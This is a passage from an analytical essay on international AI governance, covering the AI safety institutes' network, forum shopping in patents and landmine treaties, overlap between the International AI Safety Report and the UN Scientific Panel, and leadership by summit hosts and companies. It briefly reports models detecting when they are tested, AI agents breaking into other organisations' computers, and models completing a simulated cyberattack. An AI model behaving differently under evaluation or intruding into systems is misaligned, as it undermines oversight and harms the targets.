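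But climate policy kept a core of near-universal institutions. The Paris Agreement came out of the UN's universal climate talks, and the IPCC's members are governments from nearly the whole world. The precedent therefore supports having many bodies around such a core, rather than many bodies alone. It is also unclear whether this arrangement has succeeded, since global carbon dioxide emissions are higher now than in 2009.

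Roberts and colleagues also apply their argument about rivalry unevenly. They doubt that a central body is viable because the United States and China distrust each other, but aligned targets and ways of resolving conflicts would need the same two governments to agree. Their best answer is that cooperation in one forum can continue while another is stuck, which is a real advantage that a single body might lack. In 2024 they were sceptical that the UN could create an expert body to align everyone's efforts, but the General Assembly has since created the Scientific Panel.

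### The institutes' network

The network of AI safety institutes is a practical test of these arguments, because it is small, specialised and informal. Government bodies from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States launched it in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. In their mission statement, published by Canada's innovation ministry as ISED's *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), they described themselves as technical organisations that would advance AI safety, help governments and societies understand the risks, and suggest solutions. They had agreed to cooperate only six months earlier, at the Seoul summit, which supports the claim that small groups form quickly.

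Two members were already testing models together. The American and British governments had agreed in April 2024 to develop safety tests jointly. Jackson (2024) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that in August the two companies had agreed to give the American institute access to new models before and after release, and that the institute planned to work with its British counterpart on feedback to the companies. By the end of the year the two institutes had published joint evaluations of a model from each company.

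The wider network's first joint exercise, in November 2024, used Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights Meta had already published, so nobody had to share anything confidential. By contrast, two governments that trusted each other's security examined unreleased models, which fits the trade-off between breadth and depth.

In 2025 the British and American AI safety institutes and their international network all dropped "safety" from their names. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February and stopped working on bias and free speech, according to Cronicaweb's *Keir Starmer elige seguridad de inteligencia artificial sobre preocupaciones de seguridad 'despierta'*. Later that year the Trump administration renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* links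 this move away from "safety" to the administration's broader approach. In December the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025) reports that AISI, which announced the change, also became the network's coordinator.

When the name changed, the members narrowed their focus to how to measure and test AI systems. The official explanation, in the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, cites long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The order of events suggests that American preferences also mattered, though the statement does not mention them.

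Supporters of flexible bodies can reasonably count it as a success that the United States stayed in the network under an administration that disliked the network's original name. A treaty organisation with "safety" in its charter might have lost its most important member. But the members kept the network together partly by aiming lower, much as the Paris negotiators did.

In July 2026 the network met in Seoul and finished its first best-practice guidance, which advises independent evaluators on how to define what they are testing, make results comparable, draw out a model's full abilities and keep usable logs. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) also describes essays by the Singaporean, Canadian and French institutes on testing whole systems, what evaluators should disclose, and what to prioritise when resources are short. It reports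 no new joint tests. The network still had the same ten members as at its launch.

The guidance came out about 20 months after the launch. The UN General Assembly called for a scientific panel in September 2024, and Finlay (2026), in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, records that the Panel released its first assessment on 1 July 2026, about 21 months later. The comparison is rough because the two documents serve different purposes, but the ten like-minded members published hardly any faster than the 193-member UN.

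### When Washington closed the door

In September 2026, the Trump administration told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American authorities had judged them secure, according to Bloomberg reporting in NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. Anthropic then stopped British officials from reviewing Claude Mythos 5.1 (LBC, *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*). It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*).

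Washington reversed the policy around 11 October, after lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. He was confident that AISI would be able to test the latest models, but told Bloomberg that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

If one of the ten institutes closed, nine would remain, which is the redundancy that Kerry and colleagues admire. But many of the most important models come from a few American companies, so a single request from the US government could end the network coordinator's access to them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that AISI has no legal power to make companies share models and relies on their goodwill.

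The American institute could not easily have taken over. In November, under its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, an Associated Press report reproduced by HeadTopics, puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, said the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear this could let officials alter or suppress the findings, while others think it could bring the centre more attention and money.

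Some members have made new arrangements alongside the network. On 13 October Britain and Canada renewed their own partnership, agreeing to share information on the risks of frontier models and to explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). In November governments and seven companies, among them Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, backed a declaration launched from Paris. The text, published by the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), says that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. Britain and Japan offered their institutes' expertise. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that the companies promised to disclose known risks and that a public directory would collect non-sensitive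 test results, but that the French announcement gave no timetable or sanctions.

In practice, polycentric governance means that when one arrangement has problems, governments quickly add another that is no more binding. Roberts and colleagues wanted governments to strengthen existing institutions first, but the autumn's diplomacy mostly did not do that. Finlay, who runs the Partnership on AI, suggests an approach closer to theirs. She calls the network one of the most tangible results of the AI summits and wants to link the institutes' work with the UN's Scientific Panel. That could give the institutes' methods a worldwide audience without giving every government access to confidential models.

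AISI's latest results show what a specialised body can do when it does have access. On 1 December it reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had completed its hardest cyberattack test, a simulated company network that holds sensitive research. Staff had spent five months designing, building and securing the test. It was completed the first time AISI used it, and GPT-6.2 Astra needed just over five hours without human help, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). The simulation had no human defenders, and AISI ran the models without their usual safeguards, so the result doesn't show that they could break into a well-defended company. AISI nevertheless described its findings as a floor because it expects the models can do more than it saw.

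Few organisations could have produced that evidence, and a large assembly of states would probably have taken much longer to commission the test. But one national institute did this work, not the network. The speed of the models surprised even AISI, one of the quickest and best-funded bodies in the field, so a small specialised body can fall behind too.

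## Forum shopping, duplication and coordination

Forum shopping means choosing, leaving or creating a venue because it favours one's own aims. The term comes from the courts, where plaintiffs look for the jurisdiction most likely to rule in their favour. Governments can do the same in any field with several international bodies. In *Forum-shifting and Contests of Principles*, a chapter first printed in 2000, Braithwaite and Drahos (2020) think the tactic mattered little between states before the Second World War, because there were too few bodies to choose from.

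Cihon and colleagues distinguish four forms:

- **Moving an issue to another venue.** Developed countries took the rules on patents out of a UN agency and into trade talks.
- **Leaving an organisation**, often in the hope that it will change to win the member back. The United States left UNESCO in 1984 and again in 2018.
- **Creating a new venue.** In the 1990s, states that wanted to ban landmines wrote a treaty outside the established weapons forum.
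- **Working in several at once** so that they compete. When the trade talks gave the WTO authority over patents too, the UN agency had to compete with it for American support.

Braithwaite and Drahos add a related tactic, forum-blocking, in which a powerful state keeps a subject off an organisation's agenda. They found one clear example, copyright at UNESCO, where an official told them the subject was not a priority.

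Power matters a great deal in forum shopping. Cihon and colleagues observe that the United States led most of the successful moves between forums. Companies can also choose among forums. In 2020, leading AI firms had representatives in the OECD's expert group on AI but seemed to give less priority to UN meetings such as the Internet Governance Forum.

### How patents moved to the WTO

UNCTAD, the UN's conference on trade and development, tried to take up intellectual property as a trade matter. According to Cihon and colleagues, developed countries resisted and pushed the subject first to the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a UN agency, and then to the WTO, over the protests of developing countries.

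Morse and Keohane (2014), in *Contested multilateralism*, explain the second move. In the late 1970s American companies wanted stronger patent protection in developing countries and asked WIPO to update the Paris Convention, an older patent treaty, but developing countries wanted lower minimum standards for themselves. Each country had one vote in WIPO, so the companies and the governments behind them could not win there.

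In the Uruguay Round of trade talks, the same governments could offer access to their markets in return for stronger intellectual property rules. The ministers who opened the round in 1986 promised that it would be "without prejudice to other complementary initiatives" such as WIPO's, and developing countries expected to discuss little more than counterfeit goods. The United States secured a much broader negotiation, partly by threatening trade sanctions. The resulting 1994 agreement, TRIPS, was almost identical to a draft that the talks' secretariat had written. Developing countries had to accept it or lose the round's tariff cuts.

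The move from WIPO to the WTO made the rules much stronger, because WTO members can bring a case against a country that breaks them. American companies had good reason to call it a success. But developing countries, which had enough votes in WIPO to block stronger rules, lost that protection. They had also misjudged what they were agreeing to negotiate.

Developing countries later used the same tactic. Helfer's *Regime Shifting* describes how they took intellectual property into four other regimes, on biodiversity, plant genetic resources, public health and human rights, where the mandates suited them better. This probably explains part of the overlap that Raustiala and Victor found in the rules on seeds. Each side moved to the forum where it was stronger, and the field ended up with more rules and less agreement about which ones took precedence.

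### How the landmine ban left its forum

In the mid-1990s the only treaty that regulated landmines was the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), and its rules were very weak. Many European governments wanted stricter rules but could not get them through the convention's review conferences. States and campaigners began separate talks, and in December 1997 governments signed the Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel mines. It took effect in less than two years, faster than any earlier treaty of its kind. Norway led a similar process that produced a ban on cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, China and Russia opposed both bans.

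Moving the landmine negotiations out of the CCW hurt the states that didn't join the new treaty much less than moving patent rules into TRIPS hurt those that objected. The states outside the landmine treaty kept their mines and their votes in the CCW, whereas a developing country that refused TRIPS would have lost its tariff cuts. But the largest military powers never accepted the ban, and a treaty that states join voluntarily can also lose members. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states announced that they were leaving the Ottawa Convention because of the threat from Russia.

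Governments now face the same choice over autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets with little or no human control. The CCW has 128 parties and decides by consensus, so a single state can block a new measure. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules at the review conference in Geneva in November 2026, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the compromise gives government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Guterres had wanted a binding instrument by the end of 2026.

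After the conference, some observers and former military officials said states should be ready to consider a process outside the convention (InfoCom, *UN: Agreement on New Talks on Autonomous Weapons*, 2026, in Greek). Activists were already threatening such a move when Cihon and colleagues wrote in 2020, and the threat alone has not produced a treaty.

The Ottawa route would probably suit autonomous weapons better than frontier AI models. Many armies can buy or build drones that choose their own targets, so a ban among willing states would cover a fair number of weapons. A treaty on frontier models without the United States and China would cover hardly any of them.

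### Competitive regime creation

Morse and Keohane use a narrower term, competitive regime creation, for the landmine ban. It means that a coalition unhappy with an existing institution sets up a new one to challenge it, and the new body's rules or practices conflict with the old one's or significantly modify them. Morse and Keohane call it regime shifting when the coalition instead turns to another institution that already exists, as with patents.

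Forum shopping requires only a preference for one venue over another. A government that sends its best AI experts to the OECD instead of the ITU is forum shopping, but may not be challenging either body. A new organisation such as WAICO would be a competitor only if its rules or practices came to conflict with those of an existing body.

Morse and Keohane argue that a coalition that cannot change an institution from inside can challenge it if another forum is available. The institution would normally change at that point to avoid losing authority. It may not, either because its officials do not believe the coalition's threat or because someone with a veto blocks the change. The talks on autonomous weapons fit the second explanation.

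Gavi, the vaccine alliance that Ho and colleagues suggested as a model for widening access to AI, is an example of the first. In 1990 the WHO and four other organisations agreed to start the Children's Vaccine Initiative, which the WHO took over and then neglected. When critics tried to move the initiative to the World Bank, the WHO misjudged how serious they were and announced in 1999 that it would close the initiative. Gavi opened the next year outside the WHO's structure, with money from the Gates Foundation, and worked better with industry and civil society. The WHO became a partner in Gavi but lost much of its authority over vaccines.

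A challenge can also improve the older institution. Germany thought the International Energy Agency gave too little attention to renewable energy, so with Denmark, Spain and others it founded the International Renewable Energy Agency in 2009. The United States opposed the new agency at first but later signed up. The older agency then seems to have become more positive about renewables. According to *Contested multilateralism as credible signaling*, states that mount such a challenge lose some cooperation at first, which convinces others that they are serious and can lead the two institutions to accommodate each other. The paper tests whether this idea is plausible with two case studies, which are not enough to show how often it happens.

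### When a second body is useful

Two bodies duplicate each other when they do the same job with the same information for the same users. Closing one would save money and lose little. Overlap between them is useful when one could notice what the other missed, or carry on if the other closed.

How much a second assessment helps depends mostly on how independent it is of the first, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose one scientific assessment has a 20% chance of missing an important danger. If a second is equally likely to miss it and fully independent, the chance that both miss it is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. If half of each one's misses have a shared cause, such as reliance on the same flawed test, the chance is about 11%. If the second repeats the first, the chance stays at 20%.

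### Two reports, one chair

AI has a real pair of this kind, the International AI Safety Report and the report of the UN's Scientific Panel.

| | International AI Safety Report | Scientific Panel's report |
|---|---|---|
| Who asked for it | governments at Bletchley in 2023; the UK government commissioned it | the UN General Assembly, in 2025 |
| Latest edition | second, February 2026 | first (preliminary), July 2026 |
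| Who writes it | a team of more than 30, with over 100 experts contributing | the Panel's 40 members |
| Yoshua Bengio's role | chair, with ultimate responsibility | co-chair, with the journalist Maria Ressa |
| Subject | emerging risks from the most capable general-purpose AI | opportunities, risks and impacts in seven domains |
| Policy recommendations | none | none |

The Safety Report and the UN Panel have other links besides Bengio. The Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir among its senior advisers, and both also sit on the UN Panel. Its secretariat is split between AISI in London and Mila, the AI institute in Quebec that Bengio founded. According to Mila, several of its people also contributed to the UN report.

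The findings overlap most on frontier risks. Both reports describe an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that wait for solid evidence may act too late. Bengio and colleagues add that acting too early can lock in ineffective measures. Both warn that models increasingly detect when they are being tested, which makes the tests less reliable. Both also find that AI agents are improving quickly at longer software tasks, that criminals already use AI in cyberattacks, and that methods for managing the risks lag behind.

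The two reports differ on other subjects. Bengio and colleagues narrowed the 2026 edition, partly to complement the UN Panel, leaving out bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright, which the 2025 edition had covered. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) also covers health, education, human rights, child safety and culture. It puts more weight on concentration, estimating that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China 15%.

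The Panel did not stop covering frontier risks in return, so the two reports still duplicate each other on that subject. Their agreement on those risks is weaker evidence than agreement between separate teams would be, because the same person led both reports and they drew on much of the same research. If existing tests systematically miss something, both reports could miss it.

The redundancy is more useful politically. If the British government stopped funding the Safety Report, the UN Panel could continue, and the Safety Report could likewise continue without the Panel. The Safety Report has advisers nominated by 29 countries, including China but not the United States, and by the EU, the OECD and the UN. The UN Panel includes two Americans and two Chinese scientists, all serving in a personal capacity. A government that distrusts a report with a British secretariat may accept one from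 the UN.

Neither report makes policy recommendations. Bengio told reporters in July that they would make the Panel's work very politicised, according to Global Issues' *UN Artificial Intelligence Panel Launches Report Ahead of Global Conference* (2026). That is a good reason for each body, considered separately, to avoid them, but it leaves governments without policy advice from either report.

### Rules that help bodies fit together

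The two reports fit together partly because Bengio's team adjusted one of them. An institution's founders can make such adjustments easier or harder when they write its rules.

Membership rules affect which governments have a reason to turn to another body. The International Energy Agency dates from the oil shock of the 1970s, and one scholar whom Morse and Keohane cite describes its membership rules and procedures as "frozen in time", which made it slow to adapt. Overlapping membership helps coordination, because a government that belongs to two bodies can notice a contradiction and raise it in both. The 118 countries that the Advisory Body found in none of the seven initiatives it reviewed could not raise contradictions between them in this way.

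Any voting rule will give some members a reason to leave. Developed states could not get what they wanted under WIPO's rule of one vote per country, so they took intellectual property to a forum where they had more leverage. The CCW's consensus rule lets a few military powers block a large majority, and some states in that majority now talk of leaving. The founders of an AI body with wide membership would have to choose whether to risk losing the powerful states or the majority. Weighted votes or separate optional agreements could reduce the problem but probably not remove it.

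Other bodies pay more attention to rules that are legally binding. After states adopted TRIPS, WIPO's members instructed the agency to help countries comply, which they would have had much less reason to do if TRIPS had been a voluntary code. But conflicts between binding rules are also more serious. The UN Security Council required states to freeze the assets of people it listed as linked to Al-Qaida, and the EU passed a regulation to do so. Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi national on the list, sued. In 2008 the European Court of Justice struck down the regulation as it applied to him because he had had no proper chance to defend himself.

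Article 103 of the UN Charter covers such conflicts by putting obligations under the Charter above those in other agreements, but it did not stop the court. In 2009 the Council created an ombudsperson to review requests for removal from the sanctions list, and in 2011 it made her recommendations to remove someone much harder to overrule. By 2013, 26 people had come off the list through this process and only 3 had tried and failed. The conflict between the two institutions seems to have made the sanctions fairer, although it took most of a decade.

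Clauses on relations with other bodies therefore work best when they give someone a specific task. The promise that the Uruguay Round would not prejudice WIPO's work did not protect WIPO, and the Bletchley phrase about existing fora gave them no tasks. By contrast, the UN Panel must present its findings at every Global Dialogue (Center on International Cooperation, *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI*, 2026). The Panel published its first report days before the Dialogue opened in Geneva.

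Shared staff and evidence make coordination easy. Bengio can find out what both reports are planning without anyone calling a meeting. But sharing also means a loss of independence, as in the invented example above, so it suits facts that are expensive to collect better than judgments that someone should double-check.

The September 2027 review of the Global Digital Compact, the agreement on digital technology that UN members adopted in 2024, gives separate bodies that want to influence it a rough common deadline for their work. The second Global Dialogue is due in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Its co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, must also hold talks among governments to agree on priorities for AI governance. The results will feed into the review.

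A coordinating office can help if it has some leverage over the agencies it coordinates. By the early 1990s, donor governments thought the WHO was failing to coordinate the global response to AIDS. They backed a joint programme, UNAIDS, and UN agencies may have accepted it only because donors threatened to give their AIDS money bilaterally instead. UNAIDS opened in 1996 and organised the agencies' work through shared groups in each country. An office that can only ask for cooperation is much weaker, as the UN Environment Programme was when the ozone and climate regimes contradicted each other.

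### A hundred and five links

The case for a coordinating office often rests on a simple calculation. If each of the 15 bodies in Guey and colleagues' sample had to keep in touch with every other, they would need 15 × 14 / 2 = 105 two-way links. If each reported only to a separate central office, they would need 15. With a hundred bodies, the figures are 4,950 and 100.

But many of the 105 links would have no purpose. An African Union strategy for economic development and a network of institutes that test models need little regular contact. If the fifteen fell into three groups of five with related work, each group would have 10 links within it, or 30 in all, and one contact person for each group would add 3 more. The total of 33 is much closer to the hub's 15, and this arrangement needs no new office.

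Links also differ in how much work they involve. A central office would have to understand the work of all fifteen bodies, and its staff would decide what to pass on. A powerful government that controlled the office's appointments could keep an awkward finding from reaching the other bodies. If the office lost its budget, all fifteen links would fail at once.

Some links between bodies already exist at no extra cost, because a country that belongs to two bodies can pass information between them. Links provide only information, which would not have been enough to settle the contradiction between the ozone and climate regimes.

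### The record since 2023

Cihon and colleagues thought that AI governance would remain fragmented for some time and suggested watching for three signs: conflict, where the principles or rules of different bodies contradict each other; coordination, where bodies take steps to complement one another; and "catalyst", where bodies fill gaps without anyone directing them. They proposed surveys of experts, maps of how institutions connect and automated comparison of texts. *Fragmentation and the Future*, a later version of the paper, asks whether the landscape is organising itself or is "simply inadequate".

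The clearest evidence of conflict between forums concerns autonomous weapons. In October 2026, 163 states in the General Assembly's disarmament committee, the First Committee, supported a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. A month later, the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding one. Many governments took part in both, so the conflict comes mainly from the forums' different voting rules.

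Elsewhere the signs of conflict are weaker. Guey and colleagues give some instruments very different orientation scores, but the scores measure what the texts emphasise, and a country can pursue both safety and development. There appears to be no documented case of one international AI body requiring something that another forbids. That may not be very reassuring, because most AI instruments are voluntary. More conflicts would probably appear if governments adopted more binding rules.

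Coordination has a better record. Bengio and colleagues narrowed the International AI Safety Report to complement the UN's, GPAI merged into a partnership with the OECD, and the ten AI safety institutes have tested models together. The UN's own two processes are permanently connected because the Panel must present its findings at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

Most of these steps involve exchanging information or dividing up research, and some depend on a few people or governments. After the first Global Dialogue, its co-chairs reported that views still differed on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance". The Panel's scientists also describe the dozens of governance instruments already in use as fragmented, and add that the instruments' users rarely measure whether they work. The test could therefore give a good result even if two bodies were coordinating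 on guidance that had no effect.

Since 2023 governments have filled three gaps by creating a scientific panel for all UN members, a forum where they all have a seat, and a network for testing methods. Gaps remain in incident warning and compliance checking, apart from the channel between the United States and China.

Talks on autonomous weapons within the CCW have gone on for more than ten years, and the new mandate runs until 2028. States have filled the gaps that were easy to fill, which is some evidence of self-organisation, but they have left the ones that would require them to disclose secrets or accept limits.

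None of this is the regular monitoring that Cihon and colleagues wanted. They suggested that the OECD's AI Policy Observatory or the UN's Chief Executives Board, which brings together the heads of UN organisations, review and report on the results. Neither appears to have published such a review, so it is hard to tell whether conflicts are becoming more common or only easier to notice.

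## What it means to lead, and whether companies or summit hosts can

Every AI body that has opened since 2023 exists because someone proposed it, persuaded others to join and found people to run it. Leadership in international cooperation means doing this kind of work to move others towards a joint arrangement they would not have reached alone, or not as soon.

Hosting, power and formal authority can all help a leader, but a government may have any of them without leading. A host supplies the venue, guest list and agenda. Norway and Finland were not hosts when they launched their Call for Control of Frontier AI Models during the UN General Assembly in September 2026. The call had 22 endorsements at first, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados* (2026) reports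 that 32 states and the European Commission had endorsed it two months later.

Power is the ability to make others act or to stop them. The United States had enough power to disable the WTO's appeals body in 2019, but it did not lead the other members to a replacement. Formal authority is a legal right to decide. Guterres had no authority to create an AI agency, as he told reporters in 2023, yet he kept the idea on governments' agendas for more than three years.

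### Three ways of leading

*Political leadership and regime formation* (Young, 1991) distinguishes three forms of leadership in the talks that create international regimes. Structural leaders turn resources such as money or market access into bargaining leverage, as the United States did when it threatened trade sanctions during the patent negotiations. Entrepreneurial leaders frame the issues and broker a deal that the parties can accept. Intellectual leaders supply ideas that change how others understand the problem, sometimes years before anyone negotiates.

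The history of Antarctica suggests that a good idea is not enough. By 1948 seven countries claimed parts of the continent, and some claims overlapped. The Chilean lawyer Julio Escudero suggested that governments set their claims aside for some years while their scientists cooperated. Nobody put enough diplomatic effort or resources behind a settlement, and the talks failed. A decade later the United States convened new negotiations, and in 1959 twelve countries signed a treaty that froze the claims, much as Escudero had proposed.

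Young was describing individuals, who usually lead on behalf of a state or an organisation. British leadership on AI, for example, has depended a good deal on who was prime minister. Rishi Sunak hosted the Bletchley summit, Keir Starmer declined to sign the declaration of the Paris summit in 2025, and Andy Burnham joined new talks led from Paris in 2026.

### Four tests

Young's distinctions and the history of other regimes suggest four questions to ask about any candidate:

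1. Can it bring in those who build frontier AI? In practice that means the United States, China and their main developers.
2. Do others accept its right to lead? Governments that do not can take the issue elsewhere, as developing countries did with patents after TRIPS.
3. Can it staff the work? Someone has to test models, read reports and notice broken promises after the ministers have gone home.
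4. Will it bind itself? Others have little reason to accept limits that the leader avoids, particularly if they compete with it.

Structural leadership helps most with the first test, brokering with the second, and expertise with the third. The fourth test is about credibility, and a candidate can sometimes lead despite failing it, as the five recognised nuclear powers did with the NPT. A candidate that fails one test may also find a partner that passes it.

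These tests concern who can lead, not who should. Tallberg and colleagues similarly divide research on AI governance into empirical questions about why the existing arrangements look as they do and normative questions about what they ought to look like. They suggest power, shared interests and ideas as explanations for the existing arrangements. They concentrate on two ideals in the normative questions, justice (how to distribute benefits and burdens) and democracy (who has political power over whom).

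Even the second test is factual, because it measures whether others accept a leader. They may accept one for poor reasons, such as dependence on its chips, or refuse a candidate with an excellent claim. Tallberg and colleagues' two sides of democracy are more useful for deciding who should lead. The "access" side requires that the people affected have a say in decisions, and the "exercise" side requires that those in charge carry out decisions effectively and openly.

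A small group of frontier companies and their governments might do well on exercise but would do badly on access. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, asked in November 2026 whether an AI laboratory should pay if its agent hacks a bank in her country. She thought it should, and said that small states often had no say in rules that affected them, according to Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“* (2026). People who care mainly about preventing a catastrophe may accept leadership by the few who could cause one, but those who think people should help write the rules they live under will object even if the rules work. Evidence about who is able to lead will not settle that disagreement.

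### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Britain was not one of the two leading AI powers in 2023, which probably made it easier for both to attend its summit. Later meetings changed a good deal in subject and in who signed.

| Meeting | Host | Main subject | Who endorsed the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Britain | risks of frontier AI | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China |
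| Seoul, May 2024 | South Korea and Britain | safety, innovation and inclusion | 27 countries and the EU for the ministers' statement, without China |
| Paris, February 2025 | France, with India as co-chair | openness, inclusion and sustainability | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission, without the US and Britain |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | India | AI's benefits, especially for developing countries | dozens of countries, including the US and China |

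At Seoul, 16 companies, including one from China, promised to define the point at which a model's risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below that point. This was much more specific than any promise a government had made at Bletchley, but it was voluntary.

The Paris summit attracted more than twice as many countries as Bletchley, according to the list from Canada's Prime Minister's Office (2025). Its declaration gave priority to making AI open, inclusive and sustainable, with safety as one aim among several. Reuters reported that the United States gave no immediate reason for not signing it, but Vice President J.D. Vance had warned the summit against "excessive regulation" (The Brussels Times, *Paris Summit*). A British spokesperson said the declaration did not do enough to address "harder questions around national security"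 (The Standard, a Kenyan newspaper).

Britain, which had started the series of summits, refused to sign the declaration of the third, France's AI Action Summit, partly because the subject had moved away from the one Britain had chosen. A host controls the agenda for a few months, and then the next host can change it. The declaration commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits but only noted the voluntary commitments made there. It also listed that year's World AI Conference in Shanghai among the follow-up events, and China used that conference five months later to propose WAICO.

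Rotating the host helps with the second test, because governments can attend without accepting anyone as a permanent leader. But it also leaves nobody responsible for follow-up, and the summits have no standing secretariat to check whether the 16 companies kept their Seoul promise.

The results that have lasted are those for which a government provided staff at home. Britain paid for the International AI Safety Report and its own institute, which became a partner for others. ISED's *Joint ministerial statement between Canada and the UK*, for example, describes cooperation between the two countries' institutes as building on the Bletchley Declaration. Britain did less well on the fourth test because it has not given its institute legal power to make companies share their models.

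### The Paris appeal of November 2026

On 9 November 2026 President Emmanuel Macron tried a smaller meeting on a narrower subject, the safety of the most advanced models. About fifty people took part, many by video. They included the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, the US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent, and executives of seven AI companies, according to *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) in the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color.

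Fewer governments signed than attended. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six initial government signatories: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Ten companies and four civil society organisations also signed. By 23 November, Macron claimed the backing of 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* (2026).

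Besides the promised disclosure of known risks and test results, the signatories made commitments in three areas:

- **Evaluation.** They would develop a common framework for assessing frontier models, with attention to cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control.
- **Responsibility.** Developers would build in ways to shut their models down and let qualified independent experts assess them. Governments would clarify who is liable for large-scale damage, including damage that crosses borders.
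- **Incidents.** They would strengthen early warning and reporting of serious incidents, and study whether this needs a dedicated international mechanism.

The third area comes closest to the function missing in the Australian Medicare case, but governments and companies agreed only to study a mechanism, and the declaration is not binding. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a technology law centre at the University of Ottawa, did not object to its content but told Global News that it would not work without regulators to follow it up (*Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?*, 2026).

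One of the companies' stronger promises also depends on governments. The companies committed to comply strictly with safety standards that "competent national authorities" establish or recognise, so the promise requires nothing of them in a country whose authorities have done neither.

Macron partly exceeded what could be expected on the first test from a host outside the two leading powers. He brought in OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but the American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta had not signed when BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) reported on the declaration. A promise from American companies is fragile when their government has not joined it. In September, for example, Anthropic withheld a model from Britain's AISI at Washington's request.

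Macron also wants to do more than host. Journal du Net's *Emmanuel Macron appelle à interdire l'IA présentant un risque pour les enfants* (2026) reported that he told the newspaper Les Echos that France would promote European rules and push the Americans, Canadians and others to do the same. Two weeks later he argued that companies should have to accept the appeal's principles to gain access to markets. In Young's terms this would be structural leadership, since a company that refused would lose customers. France could not do this alone, because the EU makes the rules for its single market. ABC Color's list of participants includes the UN and the OECD but no EU representative.

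Burnham intends to put AI high on the agenda when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews. The United States and China are both members, so Britain will not have to persuade them to join, although every member must agree to G20 texts.

### What companies asked for

AI companies have more of the relevant knowledge than any summit host, but they also have a large stake in what the rules require. Their leaders have nevertheless asked governments several times to lead.

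In May 2023 Altman told a US Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most capable models, a few days before he and his co-founders published their proposal for an international authority. That July Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the UN Security Council that governments could not leave AI development to private companies alone. Altman made the same point at the G7 summit in Évian in June 2026, when he asked for an "international forum" where countries could agree on limits (SecurityWeek's *French President Urges US to Share Cutting-Edge AI*).

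The requests of September 2026 were more urgent. In 2023 the founders had mostly worried about systems that did not yet exist. Since then, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other organisations' computers, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, now called for a slower pace. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* (2026) reported that Altman and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, also supported a slowdown. Amodei suggested giving independent evaluators the kind of access employees have, so they could check whether a company followed its own safety practices and report incidents (CNA's *Singapore backs international call for greater frontier AI safeguards* (2026)). He also wanted companies to coordinate their pace and governments to cooperate globally.

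On 23 September Amodei and Altman briefed the Security Council and, according to the Associated Press, told its members that AI could be a risk to everyone. The speakers' companies were building the technology they warned about, which gives their evidence weight but also makes it harder to tell a warning from an argument for rules that suit them. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, showed the same mixture of motives in November, when he told the Barbados summit that AI was sometimes moving "faster than the speed of safety" and that it should spread more quickly, especially in the Global South.

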